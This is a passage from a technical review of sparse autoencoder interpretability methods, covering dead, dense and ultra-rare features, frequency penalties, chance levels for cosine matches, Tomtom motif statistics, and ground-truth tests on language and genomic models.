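Some features that count as dead may only be rare, as in the largest Claude dictionary. If a feature fires independently on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that it stays silent throughout $N$ inputs is about $e^{-pN}$. For example, a feature for a binding site that occurs once per million nucleotides has a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of 100,000 examples, the size Simon and colleagues use to count dead features. In a sample of 10 million, the size Templeton and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use, the chance is about 1 in 20,000.

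Sample size matters much less for features killed by outliers. It enters the ReLU formula only through $C$, which is 3.72 for 10,000 inputs and 4.75 for a million. At $\gamma = 5$, a sample 100 times larger lowers the predicted dead share only from 23% to 17%. Repeating the count on far more data is therefore a simple way to separate rare features from those killed by outliers, since many of the rare ones will fire and most of the others will not. The new data should include sequences in which the suspected pattern occurs, because a million more nucleotides from the same repetitive region would add little.

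The minimum number of activations required also changes how many features are kept. In TRAIL-UKB, Antal and colleagues trained a small transformer on the dated diagnoses of 502,383 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and fitted an SAE with 4,096 features to the residual stream after each of its two layers. Of the 8,192 features, 480 never fire in the full dataset and another 545 fire fewer than ten times. The catalogue shows only features that fire at least ten times. To compare SAEs from three separate training runs, they required at least 100 activations, which left 18,802 of 24,576 features.

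| Minimum number of activations | Features that qualify | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,712 of 8,192 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 7,167 of 8,192 | 12.5% |
| 100 | 18,802 of 24,576, over three runs | 23.5% |

The last rule excludes four times as large a share of features as the first, although its figure also averages over other training runs. Each rule suits its purpose, since a single activation shows that a feature can fire but not what it represents, and comparing two features by where they fire takes many more activations. The total also combines layers with different shares of dead features, 10.6% in the first and 1.1% in the second.

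Revival methods act on a running count, so mistaking a rare feature for a dead one during training can do lasting damage. With a window of 256,000 examples, a feature that fires once per million examples on average would not fire in about 77% of windows. AuxK would then push it towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly, and resampling would overwrite it. Google DeepMind saw a symptom of such mislabelling when training with ghost gradients. Supposedly dead features occasionally fired strongly, which made training diverge until the researchers capped the exponential used by that method. For an SAE meant to find rare motifs, the window should be several times longer than the typical gap between occurrences of the rarest motif of interest.

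## Features that fire on too many inputs

A small number of features have the opposite problem and fire on a large share of all inputs. Researchers disagree about whether to remove them.

### Reading a histogram of firing frequencies

A histogram of firing frequencies shows both overactive and nearly dead features. Researchers run the trained SAE over a large sample, calculate the share $p_i$ of inputs on which each feature $i$ fires, and count the features in each frequency range. The horizontal axis is logarithmic because the frequencies can run from one in ten million to nearly one. Dead features have a frequency of zero, which a logarithmic axis can't show, so researchers either leave them out or give them a separate bar. The sample size determines the lowest nonzero frequency that can be measured. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used about 10 million tokens, so a feature that fired once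 had a frequency of $10^{-7}$.

The frequencies add up to the L0:

$$L_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

In an SAE with 131,072 features and an L0 of 70, the average feature fires on about one token in 1,900. In SAEs of that size on Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of features (fewer than 80) fired on more than 10% of tokens. On a histogram of firing frequencies, a group that small is visible only if the vertical axis is logarithmic as well as the horizontal one. But 80 features that each fired on 20% of tokens would make up 16 of the 70 active features on an average token.

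Most papers call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, though some use a threshold of 1% or lower. The choice of threshold can reverse which SAE has more dense features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Cunningham and Conerly counted frequent features in four SAEs, including a Gated SAE, which uses separate computations to determine whether a feature fires and how strongly.

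| SAE | L0 | Features above 1% | Features above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The Gated SAE has fewer frequent features than the ReLU SAE at the first cut-off and almost 14 times as many at the second.

### The case for treating dense features as artefacts

Neither TopK nor an L0 penalty specifically discourages dense features. A feature that fires on half of all inputs adds 0.5 to the L0, the same as 500 features that each fire on 0.1% of inputs. Training will keep a dense feature if it reduces the reconstruction error enough, whether or not it represents anything. L1 does discourage dense features because it penalizes the size of every activation, which may be why the ReLU SAE in the table has so few.

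Dense features also tend to be harder to interpret. With $k = 100$, Cunningham and Conerly saw dozens of features that fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. At low $k$, they did not find the densest features pathological, and they recommended training sparser SAEs. Some dense features have a simple cause, such as constant shifts that centring removes.

### Antipodal pairs and the retraining experiment

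In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue that many dense features reflect signals that are also dense in the model. They studied public JumpReLU SAEs with about 16,000 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, and used the 10% cut-off.

Many of the dense features came in pairs that pointed in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that goes both up and down. If $s$ is such a quantity and $v$ its direction,

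$$s\,v = \max(s,0)\,v + \max(-s,0)\,(-v)$$

One feature fires when $s$ is positive and the other when it is negative. If $s$ is positive about half the time, each can fire on up to half of all inputs. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each feature an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $w_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions. If two features are exact opposites, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two identical features would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked that this did not explain the high scores. The pattern also appeared in TopK SAEs and in GPT-2.

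Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the activations or from the training procedure. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B with a billion tokens, then removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense features. It should have had about as many as the first if the training procedure produced them regardless of the data. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features instead, and dense features formed as before. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

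This experiment is good evidence that the dense features depend on a particular part of the activations, but weaker evidence that the model uses each of them. The control removed the same number of directions but probably less variance, since features that fire constantly tend to account for more of it. A stricter control would remove an equally variable subspace without dense features. The experiment would also be worth repeating at a middle layer, because layer 25 is the model's last and the last two layers have more dense features than the middle ones.

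Sun and colleagues also found that the number of dense features levelled off within about 100,000 training steps and did not fall afterwards. This rules out short training as the cause, but dense features would also persist if the loss permitted them.

### What the dense features represent

Sun and colleagues sorted dense features into six classes, each with its own test:

| Signal | Test | Where it appears |
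|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout |
| Current topic of the text | More than 75% of the changes caused by steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the ten weakest output directions | Studied at the last layer |
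| First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted, or most suppressed, share it | Dense only at the last layer |
| Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | An AUC above 0.75 for predicting when the feature fires (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
| Largest principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | One pair per layer |

It makes sense for some of these signals to be dense. For example, every token has a position in its sentence, and the model needs that position to predict a full stop.

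There is causal evidence for two of the classes. The topic features respond to different things in different texts. In one article, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one side of a pair while it continued a text, and a language model judged which side's examples the continuation resembled. For several pairs, when steering changed this judgement, it usually did so in the intended direction. The judge could not decide in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Part of this gap would arise for any feature, since a continuation resembles its own text. Sun and colleagues do not rule out that these features have a fixed but very abstract meaning.

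The second case involves directions that barely affect the score of any particular token. Before the model computes those scores, it divides the residual stream by its length. Writing a large value along such a direction lengthens the vector, so the division shrinks everything else. The scores then move closer together and the prediction becomes less certain. Removing one such pair made the predictions more certain, as this account implies, and the effect was much smaller when Sun and colleagues held the divisor fixed. Features aligned with these directions make up about 40% of the dense features at the last layer, although some had a negligible effect on certainty.

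Across the whole model, Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, so each view may be right about some of the dense features.

An earlier workshop abstract on the same work, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, adds that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different individual features within it. Dense signals overlap so often that many combinations of them reconstruct the activations equally well, whereas sparse signals rarely occur together and are easy to tell apart. Dense features from two runs may therefore have low cosine similarity even when their subspaces match well. Comparing the subspaces directly, for example by the angles between them, is a better test.

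### Dense features on MLP activations

All of that evidence comes from the residual stream, and no study appears to have repeated the retraining experiment on an MLP. The closest counterpart is in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), where Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers, unlike those in an ordinary transcoder.

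They found a plausible interpretation for six of the ten, including features for content words, line breaks and commas. They were surprised that such features existed, because feature splitting might have broken them up in such a large dictionary. No two of the ten formed an antipodal pair. The two closest to opposite in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible ends of sentences, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14.

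MLP activations could contain two-sided signals despite the missing pairs. A transcoder feature describes a step of computation, and two steps triggered by opposite conditions need not have opposite effects. An SAE on the MLP output or the post-activation might still find pairs.

### Penalties, thresholds and filters

One remedy is to penalise high frequencies during training. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in 2025 on JumpReLU SAEs by adding a squared term to the L0 penalty. Up to notation, the new penalty is

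$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. Take $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$. A feature that fires on half of all inputs now costs 3.0, while 500 features that fire on 0.1% each cost 0.505 together. Under the L0 penalty alone, both cost 0.5.

Smith and colleagues kept the ordinary term because a penalty on $p_i^2$ alone is almost zero for rare features. Frequencies then bunch around the average, and the SAE has neither very frequent nor very rare features, which matters for motifs.

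On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the combined penalty largely eliminated dense features and left the rest of the histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard penalty but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

Whether the features became more interpretable depends on how one averages. Suppose an SAE has 9,900 features that fire on 0.1% of inputs and have an interpretability score of 0.9, plus 100 that fire on half of all inputs and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89, although most of the features active on any input are uninterpretable. Smith and colleagues therefore also weight each score $q_i$ by frequency:

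$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,q_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

This gives 0.23 in the example. In the experiments, the plain average showed no clear pattern. The new penalty tended to do better than the standard one on the weighted average, though Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was a real improvement, because the penalty might just split a dense feature into several rarer ones that are equally uninterpretable. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, where they describe the penalty, objected that if dense features span a subspace the model really uses, splitting them moves the SAE further from the model even if the scores improve. The researchers replied that this was plausible and presented the penalty as a proof of concept.

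The method is now widely used. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, reports that an aggressive version eliminated features that fire on more than 10% of inputs on the residual stream. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all models in the collection were trained with a frequency penalty. The absence of a dense feature from these SAEs is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks a dense signal.

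Two other remedies need no retraining. The first is to raise the activation threshold above which a feature counts as firing. This helps if a feature is dense only because of many weak, noisy activations, but it discards information if the signal is graded. The second is to ignore the threshold and use the projection of each activation onto the decoder direction, as Sun and colleagues did for their position tests.

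The second approach is to drop every feature that fires on more than a chosen fraction of inputs before analysis. This is easy to reverse, but the remaining features no longer reconstruct the activations, and the filter can remove features for common concepts along with noise.

### The cluster of ultra-rare features

Features that fire on very few inputs can be misleading too. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the MLP post-activations of a one-layer language model with 2,048 neurons. The histogram of firing frequencies had two separate humps. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and the ones Nanda looked at were not interpretable.

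These roughly 9,800 features were nearly identical detectors. Some 97.5% of their encoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, and 95% of the features fired on one input. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely. Removing the cluster reduced loss recovered only from 92% to 91%, so the useful dictionary was less than half its nominal size.

A second SAE, trained with a different random seed, had a cluster with almost the same average direction (a cosine similarity of 0.96), which suggests that the direction depends on the language model and not just on chance. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant. Forcing the features to be perpendicular to it only produced a new cluster around another direction.

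A commenter proposed that the features were dying. The L1 penalty pushes a useless feature to fire as rarely as possible, which it does best along a direction where almost all the data lie below the firing threshold. The encoders of all dying features would converge on that direction, but nothing would align their decoders. If that direction were blocked, the encoders would converge on the next best one. Dying would also slow down over time, because a feature's weights change only when it fires.

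Nanda found this explanation persuasive, but under it the features should keep getting rarer, and he saw them become more frequent late in training. A bug that let the lengths of the decoder vectors vary may also have affected the run. When he later trained on the MLP outputs of a two-layer model, he found truly dead features but few ultra-rare ones, though he had changed both the model and the activation site.

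Rarity alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature represents a rare motif. Before investigating rare features, a researcher can compare their encoder directions with the group's average, since features for different motifs should not all be similar to it. A researcher who compared decoder directions instead would have missed the problem in Nanda's SAE and counted thousands of distinct features.

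### Single letters in DNA

A 10% cut-off comes from work on text, where few concepts apply to as many as one token in ten. DNA has only four letters, so a perfect feature for one of them fires on about a quarter of positions. In the human genome, a perfect feature for cytosine (C) fires on closer to a fifth, because C and G are less common than A and T.

Guan and colleagues found such a feature in HyenaDNA, a small model that reads DNA one letter at a time. Over a stretch of 500 letters on human chromosome 14, the peaks of feature 357 consistently line up with the cytosines. Guan and colleagues do not report how often it fires, but its frequency follows from its precision and recall. If a share $b$ of positions carries a label, then

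$$p = b \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

If 20% of positions are cytosine ($b = 0.2$), a cytosine feature with perfect precision fires on 20% of positions when it finds every cytosine and on 8% when it finds 40% of them. A filter that removes features firing on more than 10% of positions would delete the first feature and keep the second. Guan and colleagues found high precision but varying recall for their single-letter features, so a filter could well have kept the ones with lower recall. Protein models have the same problem with alpha helices, which contain roughly a third of the amino acids in known structures.

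A frequency penalty would instead favor splitting the feature. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 0.6 for one cytosine feature that fires on 20% of positions. It is 0.3 in total for four features that each cover a quarter of the cytosines, for example by the next letter. Splitting the feature this way would lower the best F1 for cytosine from 1 to 0.4, as in the GATA example.

Whether a feature fires too often also depends on whether you count positions or sequences. A motif feature that fires on one letter in 10,000 is rare by position. But if its firings are independent, it fires at least once in about 96% of sequences 32,000 letters long, the length Guan and colleagues used. A filter that removes features active in too many sequences would delete it.

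A researcher can test dense features against common labels rather than filter by frequency alone. These labels include single letters, pairs of letters, local GC content and position in the sequence. For an antipodal pair, the difference between the two activations gives a single signed value to test. Features that match a common label can stay in the SAE but be left off the list of motif candidates.

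## Tests with a known answer: what a cosine match shows

A claim that a feature matches a motif with a cosine similarity of 0.6 can refer to three different calculations, and a claim that two SAEs found the same feature refers to a fourth. All four take the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, but the lists differ:

| Comparison | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Direction match | A feature's decoder direction | A reference direction for the motif in the same activation space |
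| PWM match | Letter frequencies in the sequences that activate the feature most | The motif's letter frequencies in a database |
| Track match | The feature's activation at each position of a sequence | Ones and zeros marking which positions carry an annotation |
| Dictionary match | A feature's direction in one SAE | A feature's direction in another SAE |

A cosine of 0.6 is far above chance in some of these comparisons and unremarkable in others.

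### Chance levels for directions

A PWM is a table of letter preferences and has no direction in activation space, so a direction match requires an estimated reference direction. A common choice is the average activation at known sites minus the average elsewhere.

As in the calculation of dead features, cosines between unrelated directions in $d$ dimensions have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. But researchers usually report the best match among $n$ features, and the largest of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. The best match to expect by chance is therefore about

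$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}}$$

For a dictionary of 10,240 features, this gives:

| Model and tensor | Width | Best match by chance |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters, residual stream | 320 | 0.24 |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters, MLP post-activation | 1,280 | 0.12 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters, residual stream | 1,280 | 0.12 |
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters, MLP post-activation | 5,120 | 0.06 |

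The formula gives slightly high values (the true average at a width of 1,280 is nearer 0.11), but it shows why the residual stream and the post-activation need different thresholds. With a threshold of 0.2, a dictionary of random directions would usually produce a match in the residual stream of the smaller model and almost never in its post-activation. The size of the dictionary matters much less than the width, and quadrupling it to 40,960 features raises the best match expected by chance only from 0.12 to 0.13. Searching for many motifs also raises this value a little, because $n$ is then the number of pairs of features and reference directions. For 10,240 features and 433 reference directions, the best match by chance at a width of 1,280 is about 0.15.

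A cosine match can be well above chance and still be weak. At a width of 1,280, a cosine of 0.2 is seven standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to be an accident. But the square of the cosine is the share of the feature direction's squared length that lies along the reference, which here is only 4%. The other 96% is orthogonal to the reference.

The formula also assumes that all directions are equally likely. Real activations are correlated, and features tend to point where the activations vary most. If the directions have variance $\lambda_k$ along the $k$-th principal axis, a better estimate replaces $d$ with

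$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The best cosine match by chance rises from 0.12 to 0.43 if the directions spread evenly over only 100 of 1,280 dimensions. In the layer of Evo 1 where four principal directions hold 99% of the variance, the best match by chance would be close to 1 for directions that follow the data.

Non-negative activations raise the level in a different way, by giving all vectors a shared component. Take two independent vectors whose entries are ReLU outputs of standard normal numbers. Their cosine is about $1/\pi$, or 0.32, at any width. More generally, two unrelated activation vectors with outlier severity $\gamma$ have a cosine of about

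$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}$$

which is 0.96 for $\gamma = 5$. If the reference direction is the plain average activation at GATA sites, it consists mostly of this shared component, and a feature that carries part of the mean will match the reference for every motif. Subtracting the average activation elsewhere removes the problem.

Real activations depart from the formula in both ways, so measuring the chance level is safer. A researcher can shuffle which positions count as sites, recompute the reference direction, record the best cosine in the dictionary, and repeat this many times.

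Noise in the reference direction also lowers the highest cosine a feature can reach. If estimates of the direction from two separate halves of the sites have a cosine of $r$ with each other, each has a cosine of about $\sqrt{r}$ with the true direction, provided their errors are independent. With $r = 0.64$, even a feature that matched the true direction exactly would have a cosine of only about 0.8 with either estimate.

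### Comparing two PWMs

To get a PWM from a feature, a researcher collects the sequences on which the feature fires most strongly, aligns them and counts the letters at each position. *DeepGeSeq*, a software library for models of genomic sequences, does this for the filters of convolutional networks and counts only sequences that reach 90% of a filter's maximum activation. Such a high cut-off tends to make the PWM look too specific. A feature that fires on all four GATA variants, but a little more strongly on AGATAA, could produce a table with only A at both ends. If the top sequences are copies of one genomic repeat, the letters around the motif will also look conserved.

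The obvious way to compare two PWMs is to take the cosine between their columns, each a list of four probabilities. An uninformative column, with 0.25 for every letter, has a cosine of 0.5 with any column that always has the same letter:

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1}{\sqrt{4 \times 0.25^2}\;\times 1} = 0.5$$

A feature with no letter preferences would score 0.5 against every sharply defined motif in a database. A random but sharply defined motif would average only 0.25, because two one-letter columns score 1 if the letters agree and 0 otherwise. Two columns with no letter preferences also score 1.

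Subtracting the background of 0.25 from every entry turns the cosine into a correlation. The uninformative column then becomes all zeros and contributes nothing. But correlation ignores how strong a preference is, which matters for nearly uninformative columns. Position 12 of the GATA6 profile has probabilities of 0.24, 0.24, 0.23 and 0.29. After the subtraction, its correlation with a column that is always T is 0.98, although the protein has almost no preference for any letter there. Taking one cosine over the whole table after the subtraction avoids this, because weak columns contribute little to the total.

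### How Tomtom turns a score into a p-value

Even with a good column score, we don't know in advance how to line up two motifs or whether they describe the same strand of the DNA. Trying every alignment and keeping the best inflates the score, more so for long motifs. *Quantifying similarity between motifs* (Gupta, Stamatoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2007) introduced Tomtom, a program that estimates how often a match at least as good would occur by chance.

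Tomtom's default column score is the negative Euclidean distance, $-\sqrt{\sum_a (X_a - Y_a)^2}$, which is zero for identical columns. Of the seven scores that Gupta and colleagues tested, including correlation, it was the best at finding related motifs. The calculation then has five steps:

1. Score every column of the query motif against every column of every motif in the database.
2. Rescale the scores to whole numbers from 1 to 100. For each query column $i$, record the share $f_i(y)$ of database columns that score $y$.
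3. Build up the distribution of total scores one column at a time, starting from $A_0(0) = 1$:

$$A_i(x) = \sum_{y=1}^{100} A_{i-1}(x-y)\, f_i(y)$$

4. For each alignment on each strand, find the probability that random database columns would reach at least the observed total. Keep the smallest of these probabilities, $p^*$, and correct it for the number of alignments tried, $N$:

$$p = 1 - (1 - p^*)^N$$

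5. Multiply $p$ by the number of motifs in the database. The result is the E-value, the number of equally good matches to expect by chance in a database of that size.

The corrections are large. A query 10 letters long and a target 12 letters long can overlap in 21 ways, or 42 with both strands. If the best alignment has a $p^*$ of 1 in 10,000, then $p$ is about 0.0042. JASPAR's 2024 release has 2,346 entries (Schreiber, 2025, *Tomtom-lite*), so the E-value is about 10, meaning that chance alone would produce about ten matches at least this good.

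The E-value corrects for the size of the database but not for the number of features. At a cut-off of 0.1, a dictionary of 10,240 features could produce about 1,000 matches even if every PWM were random. Tomtom's default is looser still. The manual for the MEME Suite, Tomtom's software package, gives a cut-off of 0.5 on the q-value, which estimates the share of false matches among those at least as good. Up to half of the matches in a default list may therefore be false, so researchers should state their cut-off and correct for the number of features. Computing time is no longer an obstacle, since Schreiber's faster version of Tomtom handled 16,384 queries on 32 processor threads in less time than the original took for 16 queries.

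Gupta and colleagues checked the p-values on motifs with shuffled columns and found that the p-values rarely deviated from the correct distribution by more than a factor of two. They also drew small samples of sites from JASPAR motifs and searched for the original motif. The original motif ranked first, with an E-value of at most 0.01, in 92.7% of searches with five sites and 99.0% of searches with ten. A few top sequences can therefore be enough to match a feature to a motif, as long as they are genuine sites and correctly aligned.

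Uninformative columns remained a problem, because Euclidean distance also gives two of them a perfect score. *Improved similarity scores for comparing motifs* (Tanaka, Bailey and colleagues, 2011) describes a match between the yeast motifs DIG1 and HAP4 that Tomtom reported with a p-value of 0.00014, although the aligned columns were uninformative. Correlation does not reliably solve this in practice. When Tanaka and colleagues compared single columns with every column in TRANSFAC, another motif database, a uniform column had a median correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.19 to 0.24 for one-letter columns.

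To correct this, they subtract from each column's score that column's median score against the whole database. The median Euclidean score is −0.55 for a uniform column and −1.05 for a column that is always A. After the subtraction, a perfect match scores 0.55 for the uniform column and 1.05 for the A column, so Tomtom gives higher scores to alignments that match informative columns. Tomtom now applies this correction by default.

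### Chance levels for tracks and dictionaries

The chance level of a track match depends on how often the feature and the label occur. If the feature is simply on or off, the cosine between the two tracks equals

$$\sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

so it is closely related to F1. A feature that fires on a share $p$ of positions, independently of a label on a share $b$, has an expected cosine of $\sqrt{pb}$. That is 0.2 if both cover a fifth of the sequence, like a cytosine feature and an unrelated common label, and 0.0001 if both cover one position in 10,000. Subtracting the averages first gives a correlation, which is zero on average for unrelated tracks of any frequency. Neighbouring positions are not independent, though, so the test of significance should shift the labels along the sequence and not treat each position as a separate observation.

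A low track cosine does not rule out a match. A feature that fires only on the last letter of every six-letter site has a cosine of 0.41. The cosine rises to 1 if the researcher counts recall by site, much as Simon and Zou count it by domain.

In some cases, a track can identify a feature when a direction can't. Suppose a model represents GATA sites with the direction $g$ and adds $s$ for the variant AGATAA, with strengths $z_g$ and $z_s$. For any positive $\lambda$,

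$$z_g\,g + z_s\,s = (z_g + \lambda z_s)\,g + z_s\,(s - \lambda g)$$

Peng and colleagues use this identity to show that the directions of nested features are not unique. Both sides describe the same activation with the same number of features, and because $z_s$ is positive only where $z_g$ is, each feature fires at the same places on both sides. But if $g$ and $s$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $\lambda = 1$, the AGATAA feature on the right has a cosine of only 0.71 with $s$, even though it fires in exactly the right places.

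The chance level for dictionary matches is the same as for directions. The customary threshold of 0.7 is far above it in a wide model, but a feature that mixes two others can still pass. The direction halfway between two perpendicular ones has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so a single merged feature could match two unrelated features. Peng and colleagues found a mixed feature in a dictionary of 4,096 features. It fires on mentions of "transform" in mathematics and on questions about the Transformers film franchise, which have separate features in their largest dictionary.

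To see how much ambiguity affects their results, Peng and colleagues also counted only pairs in which neither feature had a second candidate above 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different text still had 25 to 57% of their features in common, almost the same share as before. Principal components fitted to the same texts mostly shared nothing, and never more than 15%, so the overlap between SAEs is not just a consequence of similar data. This overlap shows that the features are reproducible, but not what they represent, since Nanda's cluster of ultra-rare features was also reproducible but uninterpretable.

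### A language model with known directions

In an ordinary network, nobody knows the true directions. Where they are known, the usual measure of how well an SAE recovers them is the mean-max cosine similarity. For true directions $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and learned directions $r_1, \dots, r_M$,

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j\ \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

Mean max cosine similarity is the cosine between each true direction and its closest learned direction, averaged over the true directions. It measures only how well the learned directions cover the true ones, so adding features can never lower the score. A dictionary that contained every true direction and a thousand spurious ones would score a perfect 1. Two true directions may also share one learned match. Averaging over the learned directions instead measures how closely they match true ones.

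In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories so that its true directions would be known. Each of its five layers has an MLP with 8,192 neurons, and a TopK rule lets at most eight of them fire on each token. Each neuron adds a fixed vector of 256 numbers to the residual stream, so the MLP output is exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, with an automated interpretability score of 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss.

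Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE on the output of the MLP in the middle layer and a transcoder on its input and output. They gave both the ideal settings of 8,192 features and $k = 8$, and later tried others. The table gives the MMCS with the true vectors:

| Sparsity rule | SAE decoder | Transcoder output directions |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 8$ | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, $k = 4$ | 0.378 | 0.661 |
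| TopK, $k = 16$ | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 8$ | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries), $k = 8$ | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The formula for random directions gives 0.27 for 8,192 features at a width of 256, so the SAE's best score is closer to chance than to 1. Yet the SAE reconstructed the MLP output well, with an error of about 4% of the variance. Its decoder could have contained the true vectors, but training did not produce them. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the directions a model uses.

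Korznikov and colleagues argue that an SAE can reconstruct well with convenient but unfaithful directions, while a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour. Part of the gap may also come from the transcoder's encoder. The MLP chooses its active neurons by multiplying its input by a matrix and keeping the largest values, and the transcoder's encoder has the same form and reads the same input. The SAE has to identify which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors were added together, given only their sum, and one matrix multiplication may not be enough for that. The transcoder also did better with other values of $k$ and other sparsity rules, but all of these variants keep the same kind of encoder.

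The average also doesn't show how the matches are distributed. An average of 0.465 could mean that every true vector has a poor match, or that 30% have a match of 0.97 and the rest are at 0.25, roughly the chance level. The second dictionary would be much more useful to someone looking for a particular motif, so studies like this should report the share of true directions above a high threshold as well as the mean.

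In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, then predicted each neuron's weights as an average of the weights of the sparse neurons it had absorbed. The predictions had a typical cosine of 0.60 with the real weights. After shuffling, the cosine was still about 0.15, so the chance level here is above zero. This is probably because averages of many vectors converge on whatever the vectors share.

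The experiment tests SAEs on the output of one MLP, so it doesn't show how well an SAE recovers directions in the residual stream, where the embedding, attention and the MLPs of several layers are added together.

### Simulated gene expression

A simulation can also test whether features correspond to the causes behind the data. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated gene counts from hidden variables that stand for a cell's core programmes. The simulation modifies these variables according to batch and cell type, then generates the counts through a known table of which programme affects which gene. Schuster trained an autoencoder on the counts and SAEs on the autoencoder's internal representation.

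The activations of single features correlated almost perfectly with the counts and with the modified programmes that directly determine them, but no single feature represented the original programmes. The SAE did not identify the variables significantly better than PCA and two other standard methods. A feature can therefore track a pattern in the data closely without representing the process that produced it. Similarly, a feature that fits a binding motif may represent the letters without containing any information about whether a protein binds there.

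Schuster used cosine similarity for a different question, whether features reveal which programme affects which gene. The test computed the cosine between every gene and every feature, applied a threshold to turn the values into ones and zeros, and compared the resulting table with the true one. For the best-matching programme, 75 to 95% of the entries agreed on average, depending on the threshold. These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. If 80% of the true entries were zeros, for instance, a table of all zeros would match 80% of them, and choosing the best-matching programme for each feature raises the agreement further.

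### Implanted motifs

Researchers can also insert known motifs into random DNA, so that they know the correct PWM and positions. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, did this to test networks whose first layer has 30 filters, each a pattern detector that slides along the sequence. They inserted one to five motifs, from a pool of 12 JASPAR motifs, into 200-letter sequences and trained networks to tell which motifs were present. They then used Tomtom to compare each filter with all vertebrate motifs in JASPAR, with an E-value cut-off of 0.1.

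The networks differed in their pooling window, the stretch of positions from which only a filter's highest value passes to the next layer. Classification accuracy is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Classification accuracy | Filters that match any JASPAR motif | Filters that match an implanted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling window of 2 | 0.966 | 24% | 0.7% |
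| Pooling window of 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| Pooling window of 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| Pooling window of 50, filters 3 letters wide | 0.648 | 16% | 0% |

With a window of 4, almost half the filters had a significant match in the database, but fewer than a third of those matched a motif that was in the data. The network in the last row barely learned the task, yet 16% of its filters still had a significant match. With an E-value cut-off of 0.1, up to about 10% of random filters would match by chance, so 16% or even 24% is not far above chance.

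A small pooling window preserves the positions of partial patterns, so later layers can assemble whole motifs from fragments. The filters then don't need to learn whole motifs, and a fragment can resemble many database entries. A large window blurs the positions and forces each filter to learn a complete motif. The networks with windows of 2 and 25 classified about equally well, so good performance doesn't show whether a network's filters learned whole motifs or fragments.

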